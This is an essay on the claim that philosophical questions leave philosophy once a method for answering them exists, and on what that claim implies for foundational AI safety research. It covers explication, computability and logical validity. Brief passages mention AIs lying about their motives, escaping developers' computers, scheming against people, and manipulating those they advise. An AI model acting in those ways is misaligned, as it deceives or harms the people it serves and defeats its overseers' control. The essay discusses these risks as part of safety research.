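# Whether solved philosophical problems stop being philosophical, and what this implies for AI safety research

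## The claim and its place in the debate about AI safety

In *The Value of Philosophy* (1912), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell claimed that people stop calling a question philosophical once they can answer it definitely. He used this to help explain why philosophy has so few settled results. The same idea now appears, often without Russell's name, in arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence. Several basic questions in that field look philosophical, such as what it is for a machine to have a goal, or when an influence on someone counts as manipulation. If philosophical questions tend to become technical ones, that seems to affect who should work on these questions and when, though people disagree about how.

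### Russell's explanation

Russell observes that a mathematician, a mineralogist or a historian can list established truths for as long as anyone will listen, while a candid philosopher has to admit to having nothing comparable. He attributes this partly to how people classify subjects. As soon as people can know something definite about a topic, it "ceases to be called philosophy, and becomes a separate science". The study of the heavens is now astronomy, but it once belonged to philosophy, and Newton's great work still had the words "natural philosophy" in its title. The study of the human mind likewise became psychology. Philosophy keeps what Russell calls the "residue", the questions that nobody can yet answer definitely, so it has few successes to show.

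Russell thought this was "only a part of the truth", because some questions, as far as he could see, are ones human beings will never answer with the powers they now have. His examples were whether the universe has a plan, whether consciousness is a permanent part of it or a passing accident on one small planet, and whether good and evil matter to anything except people. Philosophers have proposed answers to all of these, but none is demonstrably true.

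Russell wrote that some philosophical questions must stay insoluble unless the powers of the human intellect become quite different in kind. Anyone who hopes to hand these questions to a far more capable AI is relying on something like that exception. The chapter therefore describes two groups of questions, those that leave philosophy when someone finds out how to answer them and those that stay. Russell gives no test for predicting which group a question belongs to. He also doesn't say how much his claim depends on the word "called", so it can be read in several ways.

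### Philosophical questions and formalisation

People usually call a question philosophical if it is very general, informed people keep disagreeing about it, and they have no agreed procedure for answering it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, similarly describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions, or with questions for which they have no established methodology. Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that would settle a dispute.

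Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) briefly describes one part of philosophical practice. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself. A philosopher proposes a general analysis of a concept, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and then tests it on unusual cases. In one such case, someone reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person had a decent reason for it, yet most people hesitate to call it knowledge. The philosopher can amend the analysis or overrule the intuition, and may also consider how simple and appealing the general principle is. The philosopher hopes to reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which principles and intuitions fit together as well as they can, though two careful philosophers can reach different results.

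Formalisation means restating an informal question in terms exact enough for proof or calculation to answer. Geometry is an example. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), an online essay, remarks that geometry would be very hard to do if geometers constantly debated what points and lines are. Instead, they write down definitions, assume them and move on.

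A subject can also leave philosophy through experiment, which is largely how psychology became a science. In AI safety, much of the argument concerns formalisation because some researchers think experiments cannot study what they want to understand. Alex Altair argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the powerful artificial agents at issue did not yet exist, that existing models did not display the phenomenon, and that the information gained would not justify building a dangerous agent to study.

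### Alignment and its foundations

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want them to, or on values that people would accept. Carlsmith's target is, roughly, AIs that follow instructions, help civilisation handle its later problems, and do not "go rogue", for example by lying about their motives or escaping from the developers' computers. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes the usual idea as people somehow specifying to the system what is important and keeping significant control over what happens. Conitzer worries that people may lack the concepts to do this. In one of his thought experiments, humans serve a colony of ants and do what the ants want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. The humans build bridges and organise defence, but they never investigate the world scientifically, because no ant could have asked for that.

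Foundational AI safety research is the study of the basic concepts that safe AI depends on, such as agency, goals, reasoning under uncertainty and good values. In one part of it, agent foundations, researchers look for mathematical theories of how an idealised agent would reason and decide. Thane Ruthenis lists some of their open questions in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize essay published by the research group AI Impacts. Should a definition of agency start from an ideal agent that maximises a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), or from the internal structure that agents have in common? Is the pursuit of goals even the right thing to study? What would count as a formal definition of the "values" of a realistic agent?

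Altair describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Unlike a pure mathematician, who may study any interesting axioms, Altair wants the ones that fit real agents, and does not yet know which mathematical objects those are.

Other foundational questions are closer to ethics, and AI companies have begun hiring people to work on them. Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* (2026) mentions Amanda Askell at Anthropic and an in-house ethicist at Google DeepMind.

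Carlsmith's main example of such a question is manipulation. Suppose a company wants its AI adviser never to manipulate the people it advises. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation and giving honest reasons clearly isn't, but an emotional appeal is harder to classify. One might start by defining manipulation as choosing a message for its effect on a person's decision. This is fairly exact, but it also covers a doctor who words a diagnosis gently so that a frightened patient will accept treatment. Adding that the message must be false would exclude the doctor, but it would also exclude an adviser who steers people by choosing which truths to mention. Proposing a definition, finding a counterexample and revising the definition is philosophy of the kind Carlsmith describes, even if the result ends up as a line in a test suite.

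A very capable AI would make the problem harder, since it could predict and control people's reactions much better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. It might seem that the AI could simply ask people which kinds of influence they object to. Carlsmith gives three reasons why that may fail:

- The situation may be too complicated for a human being to follow.
- There may be no time to ask.
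- The AI may be able to tell that one way of putting the question will get one answer and another way the opposite answer, so that the choice of wording is already a case of the thing in dispute.

He thinks it plausible that, on reflection, people care about this enough that if AIs systematically manipulated humans, it would count as an existential catastrophe, a loss from which humanity's prospects would not recover.

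### Waiting, formalising now, and the fear of a lag

Deferring a question means leaving it to later researchers or future AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for this in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarises in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 29*. He argued that a discovery mostly makes information available sooner. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, having the answer sooner matters little, and people or machines will probably be better equipped to find it later. Bostrom advised working first on problems where timing does matter, and he counted AI safety among them.

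Deferral to machines has since become an explicit part of some safety plans. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines deferral as having AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It adds that this goes well only if the AIs are not scheming against people and are aligned and effective enough at the key tasks.

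Russell's claim comes up when people ask which foundational questions can wait. One possible inference is that most of them can. On this view, questions such as what an agent is or what manipulation is seem philosophical only because nobody has found a method for answering them yet, as was once true of questions about the motions of the planets. Once there is a method, they will become ordinary technical problems, which later researchers with better tools, and later AI systems, should be good at solving. Foundational work done today would then take a lot of effort to reach answers that will be easy to get later.

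This conclusion can also be reached without Russell. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the view of Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, that philosophy is a science. He considers it a non-natural science, like mathematics, with methods not starkly different from those of other sciences, and thinks it advances through the small contributions of thousands of people. If he is right, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on subproblems at once. The essay leans towards Wei Dai's opposing view, but without much confidence.

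In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog concedes that philosophical answers generally cannot be verified, but he puts the odds at perhaps 60% that AIs could in principle find the correct answers to major moral questions. He is optimistic that progress could be fast, partly because philosophy needs hardly any contact with the physical world, so a large population of capable AIs would not have to wait for laboratory experiments.

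Researchers in agent foundations conclude from the same history that they should get to work on turning philosophical questions into technical ones, because earlier questions became technical when people did that work. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), places the sub-problems of safe AI along the path described in its title and uses Bostrom's phrase for the work, "philosophy with a deadline". Ruthenis gives a further reason not to leave this work to machines. He thinks the lack of robust definitions is the main obstacle both to enlarging the field and to automating it, so the definitions would have to come first.

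Altair argues that this sort of work need not wait for technology. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking about computation, probably without experiments. Altair believes that people in the time of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, could have done the same without any idea of a transistor if they had decided that the world depended on it.

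Wei Dai argues that if philosophical questions are those for which nobody has an explicit method, then nobody knows how to teach a machine the method or check that the machine has learned it. People understand how science works better than they understand how philosophy works, and the two look quite different from outside. In a 2023 remark quoted in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Dai therefore finds it "suspicious that the same AI-based methods happen to work equally well" for both. The likely result would be AI that is strong in science and engineering but weak in exactly the questions that remain philosophical. Dai expects that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential if it followed wrong philosophical ideas. Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) does allow for some ways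 to avoid this outcome, such as a very long pause for reflection after AI arrives and before anyone colonises space.

The case for waiting, in its Russellian form, and the case for alarm share their first premise and then part company:

- Shared premise: a question stays philosophical for as long as nobody has a reliable method for answering it.
- The case for waiting adds that someone will find the method before the answer is needed, probably with the help of AI. So people can leave foundational questions until later.
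- The case for alarm adds that AI will become powerful before anyone finds the method, and that without the method AI will be poor at these questions. So leaving them until later is dangerous.

The premise leaves open when the method will be found and who will find it. Those who want to formalise the questions now agree with the optimists that the questions can become technical, and with Dai that there may not be much time.

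The company with the AI adviser could get very different advice. It could release the adviser with a rough rule against manipulation and expect later psychologists or AIs to supply the exact concept, or it could first pay people to look for a definition. If Dai is right, later AIs will have no reliable way of finding the concept either, and people will have to judge the AIs' proposals while the AIs can predict how people will react to each way of presenting them.

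## Four things the claim can mean

Hardly anyone objects to the shared premise, that a question stays philosophical until somebody has a reliable method for answering it, perhaps because it sounds like a remark about how to use the word "philosophical". But an argument about what to do now needs more than a remark about a word, and people can use the same sentence to make at least four different claims:

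- A definition. "Philosophical" means "having no settled method".
- A report about labels. Once people have answered a question, they give it another name.
- A historical regularity. Questions without a settled method tend to acquire one in time, and then they move to other fields.
- An explanation. Philosophers agree on so little because the questions they could have agreed on keep leaving.

The definition cannot turn out to be false, provided that whoever proposes it sticks to it. One can only object that it fits ordinary usage badly or isn't much use. For the same reason, nobody can predict anything from it. If a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man, then a man stops being a bachelor when he marries, but nobody can work out from the definition how many of a town's bachelors will marry, or when. Likewise, "What is manipulation?" will by definition stop being a philosophical question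 if someone finds a settled method for answering it, but the definition gives no reason to expect that anyone will or won't find one.

The report about labels is an empirical claim about speakers, not about the questions they discuss. The evidence for it would come from dictionaries, book titles and the names of university departments. It is true where people who once said "natural philosophy" now say "physics", and false where people keep the old name after they have the answer.

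The historical regularity is about the questions themselves, whatever they are called. To test it, a historian would have to list the questions that had no settled method at some date, say 1700, and count how many have one now. The usual list of sciences that came out of philosophy can't show what proportion of questions gained a settled method, because it leaves out the ones that didn't.

The explanation requires more than the regularity. If many questions left philosophy, and philosophers would otherwise have kept the credit for answering them, then philosophy's record looks worse than it is. But philosophers might disagree about the remaining questions for another reason, such as poor methods or answers that depend on people's values. The departures would then explain the missing successes but not the continuing disagreement.

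### Earlier statements of the idea

A year before Russell's chapter appeared, William James used the idea in *Some Problems of Philosophy* (1911) to answer the complaint that the sciences make progress and philosophy doesn't. He wrote that as fast as people answered questions accurately, they called the answers scientific, so that "philosophy" now means only "the residuum of questions still unanswered". Here James is mostly describing how people use labels. He also gives a reason for the relabelling that has little to do with whether anyone had finished answering the questions. After Galileo, the new mathematical way of describing nature produced more detail than one mind could hold, and mechanics, astronomy and physics became specialities. James thought the older, wider sense of "philosophy" was the worthier one and hoped the word would return to it. That change would make physics part of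 philosophy again without bringing any question closer to an answer.

James is more careful about the historical regularity. He denies that a question must be unanswerable because it has gone unanswered for two thousand years, and he is confident that people will find the right approach to what he calls spiritual questions. But he attributes the rapid progress of the previous three centuries to a discovery about one kind of question, the kind that can be treated mathematically, and warns against concluding that all philosophy must be mathematical. If he is right about the cause, past departures from philosophy are rather weak evidence about other kinds of question.

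The regularity is easier to see in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), a lecture by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin on what people mean when they say that someone could have acted otherwise. At the end, Austin wonders whether his arguments belong to philosophy or to grammar. He compares philosophy to a sun, "seminal and tumultuous", that from time to time throws off part of itself to become a planet, a cool and orderly science. Mathematics formed this way, then physics, and then, slowly and almost unnoticed at the time, mathematical logic. He suggests that a science of language may be next, a forecast that could have failed. It has done fairly well, since linguistics is now a large science with formal theories of syntax and meaning, though philosophers still argue about "could have acted otherwise". Austin called the process "kicking it upstairs" and expected plenty of philosophy to remain.

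Isaiah Berlin's *The Purpose of Philosophy* (1962) gives the clearest account of what has to change before a question can leave philosophy. It sorts questions into three baskets. People answer empirical questions, such as "Where is my coat?", by observation, and formal questions, such as "What is the cube root of 729?", by calculation. In both cases, anyone who understands the question knows roughly where to look for the answer. But when a child asks where the image in a mirror is, understanding the question doesn't tell us where to look. The image isn't inside the glass, on its surface as a postage stamp would be, or behind the mirror. Questions like this go into the third basket, and people tend to call them philosophical.

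Berlin thinks it was no mistake to put astronomy in that basket in the early Middle Ages. People believed that heavenly bodies must move in circles because they are perfect, and it was unclear how much an observation should count against such a principle. Modern astronomy began once people had settled how much it should count. So the change of name went with a real change in what counted as evidence.

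Berlin accepts that such changes recur and calls the history of thought "a long series of parricides", but he doesn't think philosophy is running out of questions. However many questions people move into the other two baskets, the number left over "does not appear to grow less". Some of these come up within science, such as whether indeterminacy is an ultimate feature of subatomic theory, which no experiment or deduction directly answers. He also describes an eighteenth-century argument, close to today's case for waiting, that natural science had once been as chaotic as ethics and politics still were, and that human genius had brought order to it. Two centuries later, "What is the purpose of human life on earth?" was still one of his examples for the third basket.

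Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, used much the same history against philosophy. In an interview with the psychologist Susan Blackmore, published in 2005, he said that philosophers often ask good questions but "have no techniques for getting the answers". He said that science solves these problems, as it did the question of what an atom is, and he could think of no case in which a philosopher had solved one. James could have accepted everything Crick said about atoms. They differ over who gets the credit, since James counts Galileo and Descartes as philosophers and Crick presumably would not. If solving a problem is enough to make someone a scientist, then by definition no philosopher has ever solved one, and the historical record could not contain a counterexample.

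### Versions current in AI safety

People who write about AI safety usually state the claim as a definition. Michael Dickens, an essayist who commented on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, defines philosophy roughly as what is left after people have moved all the problems they can formally study "using known methods" into their own fields. Dickens's examples of subjects that have left philosophy are logic, physics and, more recently, neuroscience.

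Wei Dai, replying in the same discussion, accepts the outline but changes the test. On Dai's version, a question leaves philosophy when people have "serviceable explicitly understood methods" for it. Dai worries that Dickens's phrase "formally studied" might suggest formal systems, which would be too high a bar. Kidney medicine, for example, has no axioms, but researchers know how to study it by examining patients, experimenting on rats and analysing tissue. It might still be philosophy on a strict reading of Dickens's wording, but it clearly isn't on Dai's. Because Dai's bar is lower, fewer questions count as philosophical. The concept of manipulation could stop being philosophical without a formula, as long as people had an explicit and reliable procedure for deciding what falls under it.

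Dai leaves open whether the leftover questions have anything in common besides the lack of a method. Berlin could find no other common feature. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about the remaining questions from the ones that have left philosophy. Questions about planets, numbers and the good life were once grouped together because nobody knew how to answer them, and that is a poor reason to expect the same future for all of them.

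Ruthenis says more about what a philosopher has to find, namely an "ontology", a small set of concepts that lets people divide up some part of reality and study the pieces separately. The essay borrows a condition for this from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a few high-level facts about it. H does its job if, once someone knows H, each detailed fact is approximately independent of the others:

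P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

In a spinning gear, the L's describe small patches of the metal, and H includes the speed of rotation and the material. Someone who knows H learns almost nothing about one patch by examining another, because the remaining differences are mostly small defects. On this account, philosophy as a discipline looks for concepts that divide up reality as a whole, and the sciences study the resulting pieces. A physicist needs no training in psychology because earlier thinkers already found concepts that separate the two subjects.

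This account includes a mechanism, which the bare definitions lack. Once someone has found the right concepts, newcomers can specialise, so more people can work on the subject, and money follows when practical uses become clear. The account is also easier to refute, and psychology may be a counterexample. Psychologists have had their own discipline for well over a century, yet Ruthenis takes their many competing frameworks, each good for some phenomena, as evidence that nobody has found the correct one. Psychology therefore seems to have separated from philosophy without the right concepts, which on this account are what make separation possible.

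### From a definition to a forecast

Trouble starts when people accept the claim as a definition and then rely on it as a historical regularity. The case for waiting makes this mistake if it runs as follows:

1. A question is philosophical only while nobody has a settled method for answering it.
2. "What is an agent?" and "What is manipulation?" are philosophical questions.
3. Therefore they will become technical questions in time.

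Anyone can grant (1) as a definition. Given that definition, (2) means only that nobody has a settled method for these two questions, which seems true. But (3) doesn't follow without the further premise that questions like these usually acquire a method, and only history or an argument about the particular questions could support that premise.

A commenter in the discussion with Dickens and Dai suggests avoiding the word "philosophy" and talking instead about reasoning on matters that nobody has formalised yet. Replacing the word this way is a good test for arguments of this kind. The fact that nobody has a method for these questions yet is unlikely to convince anyone that somebody will have one later.

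The case for alarm can fail in the same way. Dickens agrees with Dai that philosophy is exceptionally difficult, and considers this true "almost by definition", because people don't call a problem philosophy if they know how to make progress on it. The definition implies that people now have no method for these problems, but not that a very different mind would find them hard. The argument depends on Dai's point about training and checking an AI, which Dickens also makes elsewhere, and evidence could count against that point.

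### Hard cases

A question can have an answer, have an agreed way to check an answer, or belong to a field other than philosophy. These often go together, but they don't have to.

| Question | Has anyone answered it? | Do people agree on how to check an answer? | Who studies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which arguments in propositional logic are valid? | Yes | Yes | Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists |
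| Is knowledge simply justified true belief? | Most philosophers say no | Not by any explicit method | Philosophers |
| Is the universe finite? | No | In part | Mainly cosmologists |
| Does P equal NP? | No | Yes | Computer scientists, mathematicians |

Propositional logic deals with sentences joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". To test an argument, a student writes out every combination of true and false for the simple sentences and checks that no combination makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A machine can do this, but philosophy departments still teach it to beginners. Someone who holds the definition can reply that they teach it only as a tool and that it stopped being philosophy long ago. That reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it must give up the report about labels, at least for logic, because many people who teach and study logic still count it as philosophy.

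The question about knowledge raises a different difficulty. Most philosophers accept that cases like the stopped clock refute the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. They reached this conclusion by thinking of counterexamples, without experiments or any explicit procedure, and the question stayed in philosophy. So it seems that philosophers can answer a question without handing it to another field. A defender of Russell might reply that the real question, what knowledge is, remains open, and that philosophers have answered only a narrow question about one proposal.

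James's list of metaphysical problems includes "Is the world infinite or finite in amount?" At least as a question about space, this now belongs mainly to cosmology. Cosmologists measure how much space curves, and so far they have found no clear sign of curvature, which fits an infinite universe but also several kinds of finite one. If the universe is large enough, light from most of it will never reach us, and we may never learn the answer. The question left philosophy because people worked out what sort of evidence bears on it, even though they still haven't answered it.

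P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. As of December 2026 nobody knows the answer, and computer scientists have proved that some of their familiar techniques cannot settle it. The definition works better if a "settled method" is an agreed way of recognising an answer. An answer to P versus NP would come with a proof that other mathematicians, or a computer, could check. If a "settled method" were instead a procedure that delivers the answer, P versus NP would be a philosophical question, which almost nobody would accept.

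Berlin made a similar point with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody had a proof when he wrote in 1962, but he didn't count the question as philosophical, because people knew along what lines to proceed. That may slightly overstate what they knew, since Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, depended on much mathematics that nobody had yet developed. But they did know how to tell whether something was a proof.

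Even if the historical regularity holds, the case for waiting is weaker, because a foundational question might become technical only in the sense that people could recognise the answer if they had it. Suppose researchers agree on an exact definition of manipulation, and a company wants to know whether its AI adviser will ever manipulate anyone in that sense. The question is now technical, but answering it could still take longer than the company has.

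### The AI effect

Something similar happens with the word "intelligence". AI researchers complain of an "AI effect", in which people treat an ability as a sign of intelligence until a machine has it, then dismiss it as mere computation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler captured this by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. In the standard example, many people thought that playing chess well took intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was easy to say that fast search had been enough.

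Taken literally, Tesler's definition implies that machines never have intelligence, however much they can do. The same could happen with philosophy. If people reassign every question that AI learns to answer reliably to another field, AI will never have done any philosophy, and no evidence could count against the claim that AI is bad at it. To avoid this, people would have to fix a list of philosophical questions in advance and keep counting them as philosophical whatever happens.

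The parallel with the AI effect is imperfect. People knew what counted as winning at chess long before a machine could do it, and Deep Blue changed their minds only about what a win shows about the winner. When astronomy left philosophy, people gained an agreed way to tell whether an answer was right. The AI effect also depends on who performs the task. People still admire a human grandmaster's intelligence, whereas calculating a planet's orbit doesn't count as philosophy whether a person or a machine does it. So critics of the AI effect can fairly complain that people apply a double standard to machines, but that complaint doesn't apply to the renaming of astronomy.

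## What is settled when a question is put into formal terms

Putting a question into formal terms can quickly give people an agreed way to test answers, like the one astronomy gained when it left philosophy. But the formal question is usually a new one, and somebody still has to judge how much its answer shows about the original. That judgement is much safer in some cases than in others.

### Explication

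The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was born in Germany and later worked in the United States, gave this kind of restatement a name and a set of standards. In explication, as Carnap called it, someone replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that can do its work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes how this goes. One begins with examples and informal explanations, to pick out the use of the old concept that matters. When the logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true", for instance, he was concerned with true sentences and left true friends alone. Then one proposes rules for the new concept and judges it by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

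- Similarity. People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other concepts that are already clear.
- Fruitfulness. It helps people to state general laws, prove theorems or link the subject to a successful theory.
- Simplicity. If several candidates do equally well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

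In one of Carnap's examples, temperature replaces "warmer" as judged by touch. The thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature, a thermometer provides exact rules for applying the new concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases. The two concepts don't match perfectly, since on a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Carnap allowed even considerable differences if they made the concept more useful. For example, biologists improved their classification when they stopped counting whales as fish, although this made their concept of fish less similar to the old one.

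Carnap also explicated confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it. When scientists say that evidence E confirms hypothesis H, they may mean either of two things. Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and P(H) is its probability beforehand:

- E makes H probable: P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E makes H more probable than it was: P(H | E) > P(H).

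A positive test for a rare disease might raise the probability that a patient has it from 0.1% to 2%. The result confirms the diagnosis in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of making it highly probable.

The difference matters because of a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. Several principles about confirmation look obvious, but together they imply that any statement confirms any other. For example, the fact that it rained today seems to confirm "It rained today and ticket 7 will win the lottery", because it establishes the first half. Evidence for a statement also seems to be evidence for whatever that statement implies, and this one implies that ticket 7 will win. By these principles, the rain confirms that ticket 7 will win.

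The first step is right only if "confirms" means "raises the probability of", because the longer statement is still very improbable. The second step is right only if "confirms" means "makes probable", since whatever follows from a probable statement is at least as probable. The argument fails once people separate the two senses.

Carnap thought an explication could be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not correct or incorrect. If two exact concepts compete to replace an old one, neither concept's rules can determine which is better. The philosopher Howard Stein pointed out that people have to discuss this in some other language. In practice, that language will often be the ordinary one they were hoping to improve on.

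### Strawson's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that an exact scientific concept does not help someone who is puzzled by an everyday one. Offering one would be like giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. He thought that laying down rules for a new concept serves only "to change the subject" and leaves the typical philosophical problem unsolved.

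*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind this remark. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. So the plate seems to be neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that Jessica or Luke is mistaken. But we still don't know which step in the original argument was wrong, or why it looked right. Strawson thought a solution had to explain both.

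Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but crude. A bacteriologist who needs extremely thin slices uses a special instrument called a microtome, and nobody complains that the bacteriologist is evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also believed that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary words are vague. If so, losing those problems does no harm. The philosopher Patrick Maher defends explication but finds the pocketknife comparison unfair, because the bacteriologist's problem isn't about the pocketknife, whereas the people Strawson had in mind want to understand the ordinary concept itself.

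Whether an explication changes the subject depends on what the person asking wants to know. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 in a way that excluded Pluto, they wanted a principled way to classify the bodies that orbit the Sun, and nothing they cared about depended on the everyday concept. But if someone asks whether a friend has manipulated them, a psychologist's exact measure of influence would answer their question only if it tracked what they mind about manipulation.

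One can also introduce an exact concept and keep the old one, in which case, as Pinder notes, Strawson's charge doesn't apply. If the two concepts agree in the cases people can check, a result about the exact one is some evidence about the old one. Trying to be exact may also show that the original question was ambiguous, which is roughly what happened with confirmation. Carnap's distinction even meets Strawson's standard, because it explains both where the argument about the lottery ticket goes wrong and why it is tempting.

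### Computability

In the early 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether there was a mechanical method for deciding which formulas are provable in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". They could show that such a method exists by producing one, but to show that none exists, they would have to prove something about every possible method. To do that, they needed to know exactly what counts as a method.

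The informal idea of an "effective" method was clear enough for most purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions that lead to the result in finitely many steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. This last condition was imprecise because nobody had said exactly what counts as insight.

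Turing approached this in 1936 by asking what a person actually does when calculating. At that time a "computer" was a human being, often a clerk who did sums all day. In the passages that Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, reprint, Turing strips the clerk's work down to a few features:

- The clerk writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book, and uses only finitely many kinds of symbol. With infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
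- The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- If the clerk looks elsewhere on the paper, the new squares are within a fixed distance of the old ones.
- The clerk has finitely many relevant states of mind. The present state and the visible symbols determine what the clerk does next.
- In each basic step the clerk changes at most one symbol.

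Turing then described a machine that has, or can imitate, each of these features. It works on a long tape instead of a sheet of paper, and its internal settings correspond to the clerk's states of mind. The Turing machine is a simpler version that reads one square at a time. It takes more steps but can calculate whatever the clerk can. To address the doubt that a machine's settings could match a human state of mind, Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to go on. Anyone could then continue from the notes and the symbols without knowing what the clerk had been thinking.

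The American logician Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition that looked very different, and Turing proved that the two pick out the same functions. Both then argued that no method for deciding provability exists. Turing's argument has this form:

1. No Turing machine can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable.
2. If there is an effective method for calculating something, then a Turing machine can calculate it.
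3. Therefore no effective method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable.

Turing proved (1), which is an ordinary theorem. But (2), now known as the Church–Turing thesis, connects an exact concept with an informal one. It is a bridging premise, an assumption needed to get from a formal result to a conclusion about the original question. Turing wrote that all arguments for a claim of this sort must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Church had presented the same link as a definition. The logician Emil Post considered it a working hypothesis about the limits of human calculation, and objected that treating it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

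The evidence for the hypothesis is very good. Logicians have proposed many other exact definitions of calculability, and they all pick out the same functions. Nobody has found a function that people can calculate by an effective method and a Turing machine cannot. This evidence isn't conclusive by itself. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that all the definitions might share one systematic error. The primitive recursive functions, a large class of calculable functions, were an earlier candidate, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that anyone with enough time and paper could calculate. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the period, considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted it only after Turing's work, which starts from what a person does when calculating and explains why the limits are where they are.

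The converse of the thesis is easy to prove, even though it also uses the vague term "effective method". A Turing machine's program is a list of instructions, and a person could follow them without any insight. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't rule out a proof of the thesis, but such a proof would need premises about what all effective methods are like. Several logicians have written down such premises as axioms and derived versions of the thesis from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the claim that the axioms describe effective methods correctly is itself an unproved thesis of much the same kind. Turing later described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

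Almost everyone accepts the Church–Turing thesis anyway, with good reason. A bridging premise can be reliable without being a theorem. But it supports only conclusions about its own subject, and Turing's analysis is about human clerks. Turing's doctoral student Robin Gandy pointed out that it is a separate claim that no machine of any kind could do more than a Turing machine, though people sometimes take the thesis to imply it. An imaginary machine, for example, might complete each step in half the time of the one before. It would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time and could answer questions that no Turing machine can. Whether anything like it could exist is a question about physics, which Turing's analysis doesn't address.

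### Logical validity

In the 1960s, Kreisel presented an argument that combines informal reasoning with a theorem and does seem to settle exactly what one informal concept covers. The concept is logical validity, which means that a conclusion follows from its premises.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, calls an argument in first-order logic valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation could make its premises true and its conclusion false. We may choose any collection of things for the argument to be about and give its names and predicates any meanings among those things, but logical words such as "all" and "not" keep their meanings. "Some things are F, and some things are G, so some things are both" is invalid, because F could mean "even number" and G "odd number".

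This explanation is still informal. In particular, it leaves open which collections of things we may use, and how large they can be. Kreisel's argument places the informal concept between two exact ones:

1. If one can derive an argument's conclusion from its premises in a standard proof system, then the argument is valid in the informal sense. Each rule of the system preserves truth under every interpretation, so a chain of such steps does too.
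2. If an argument is valid in the informal sense, then it has no counterexample in the natural numbers. Whatever else we may reinterpret an argument to be about, we may surely reinterpret it to be about 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, then one can derive its conclusion from its premises in the proof system.
4. Therefore an argument is valid in the informal sense if and only if one can derive its conclusion from its premises.

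The third premise is a theorem that follows from the usual proof of Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem. The first two mention the informal concept, so they are bridging premises like the Church–Turing thesis. But they assume much less, because the first gives only a sufficient condition for validity and the second only a necessary one. It is hard to see how anyone who understood the informal explanation could reject either. The theorem then shows that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one.

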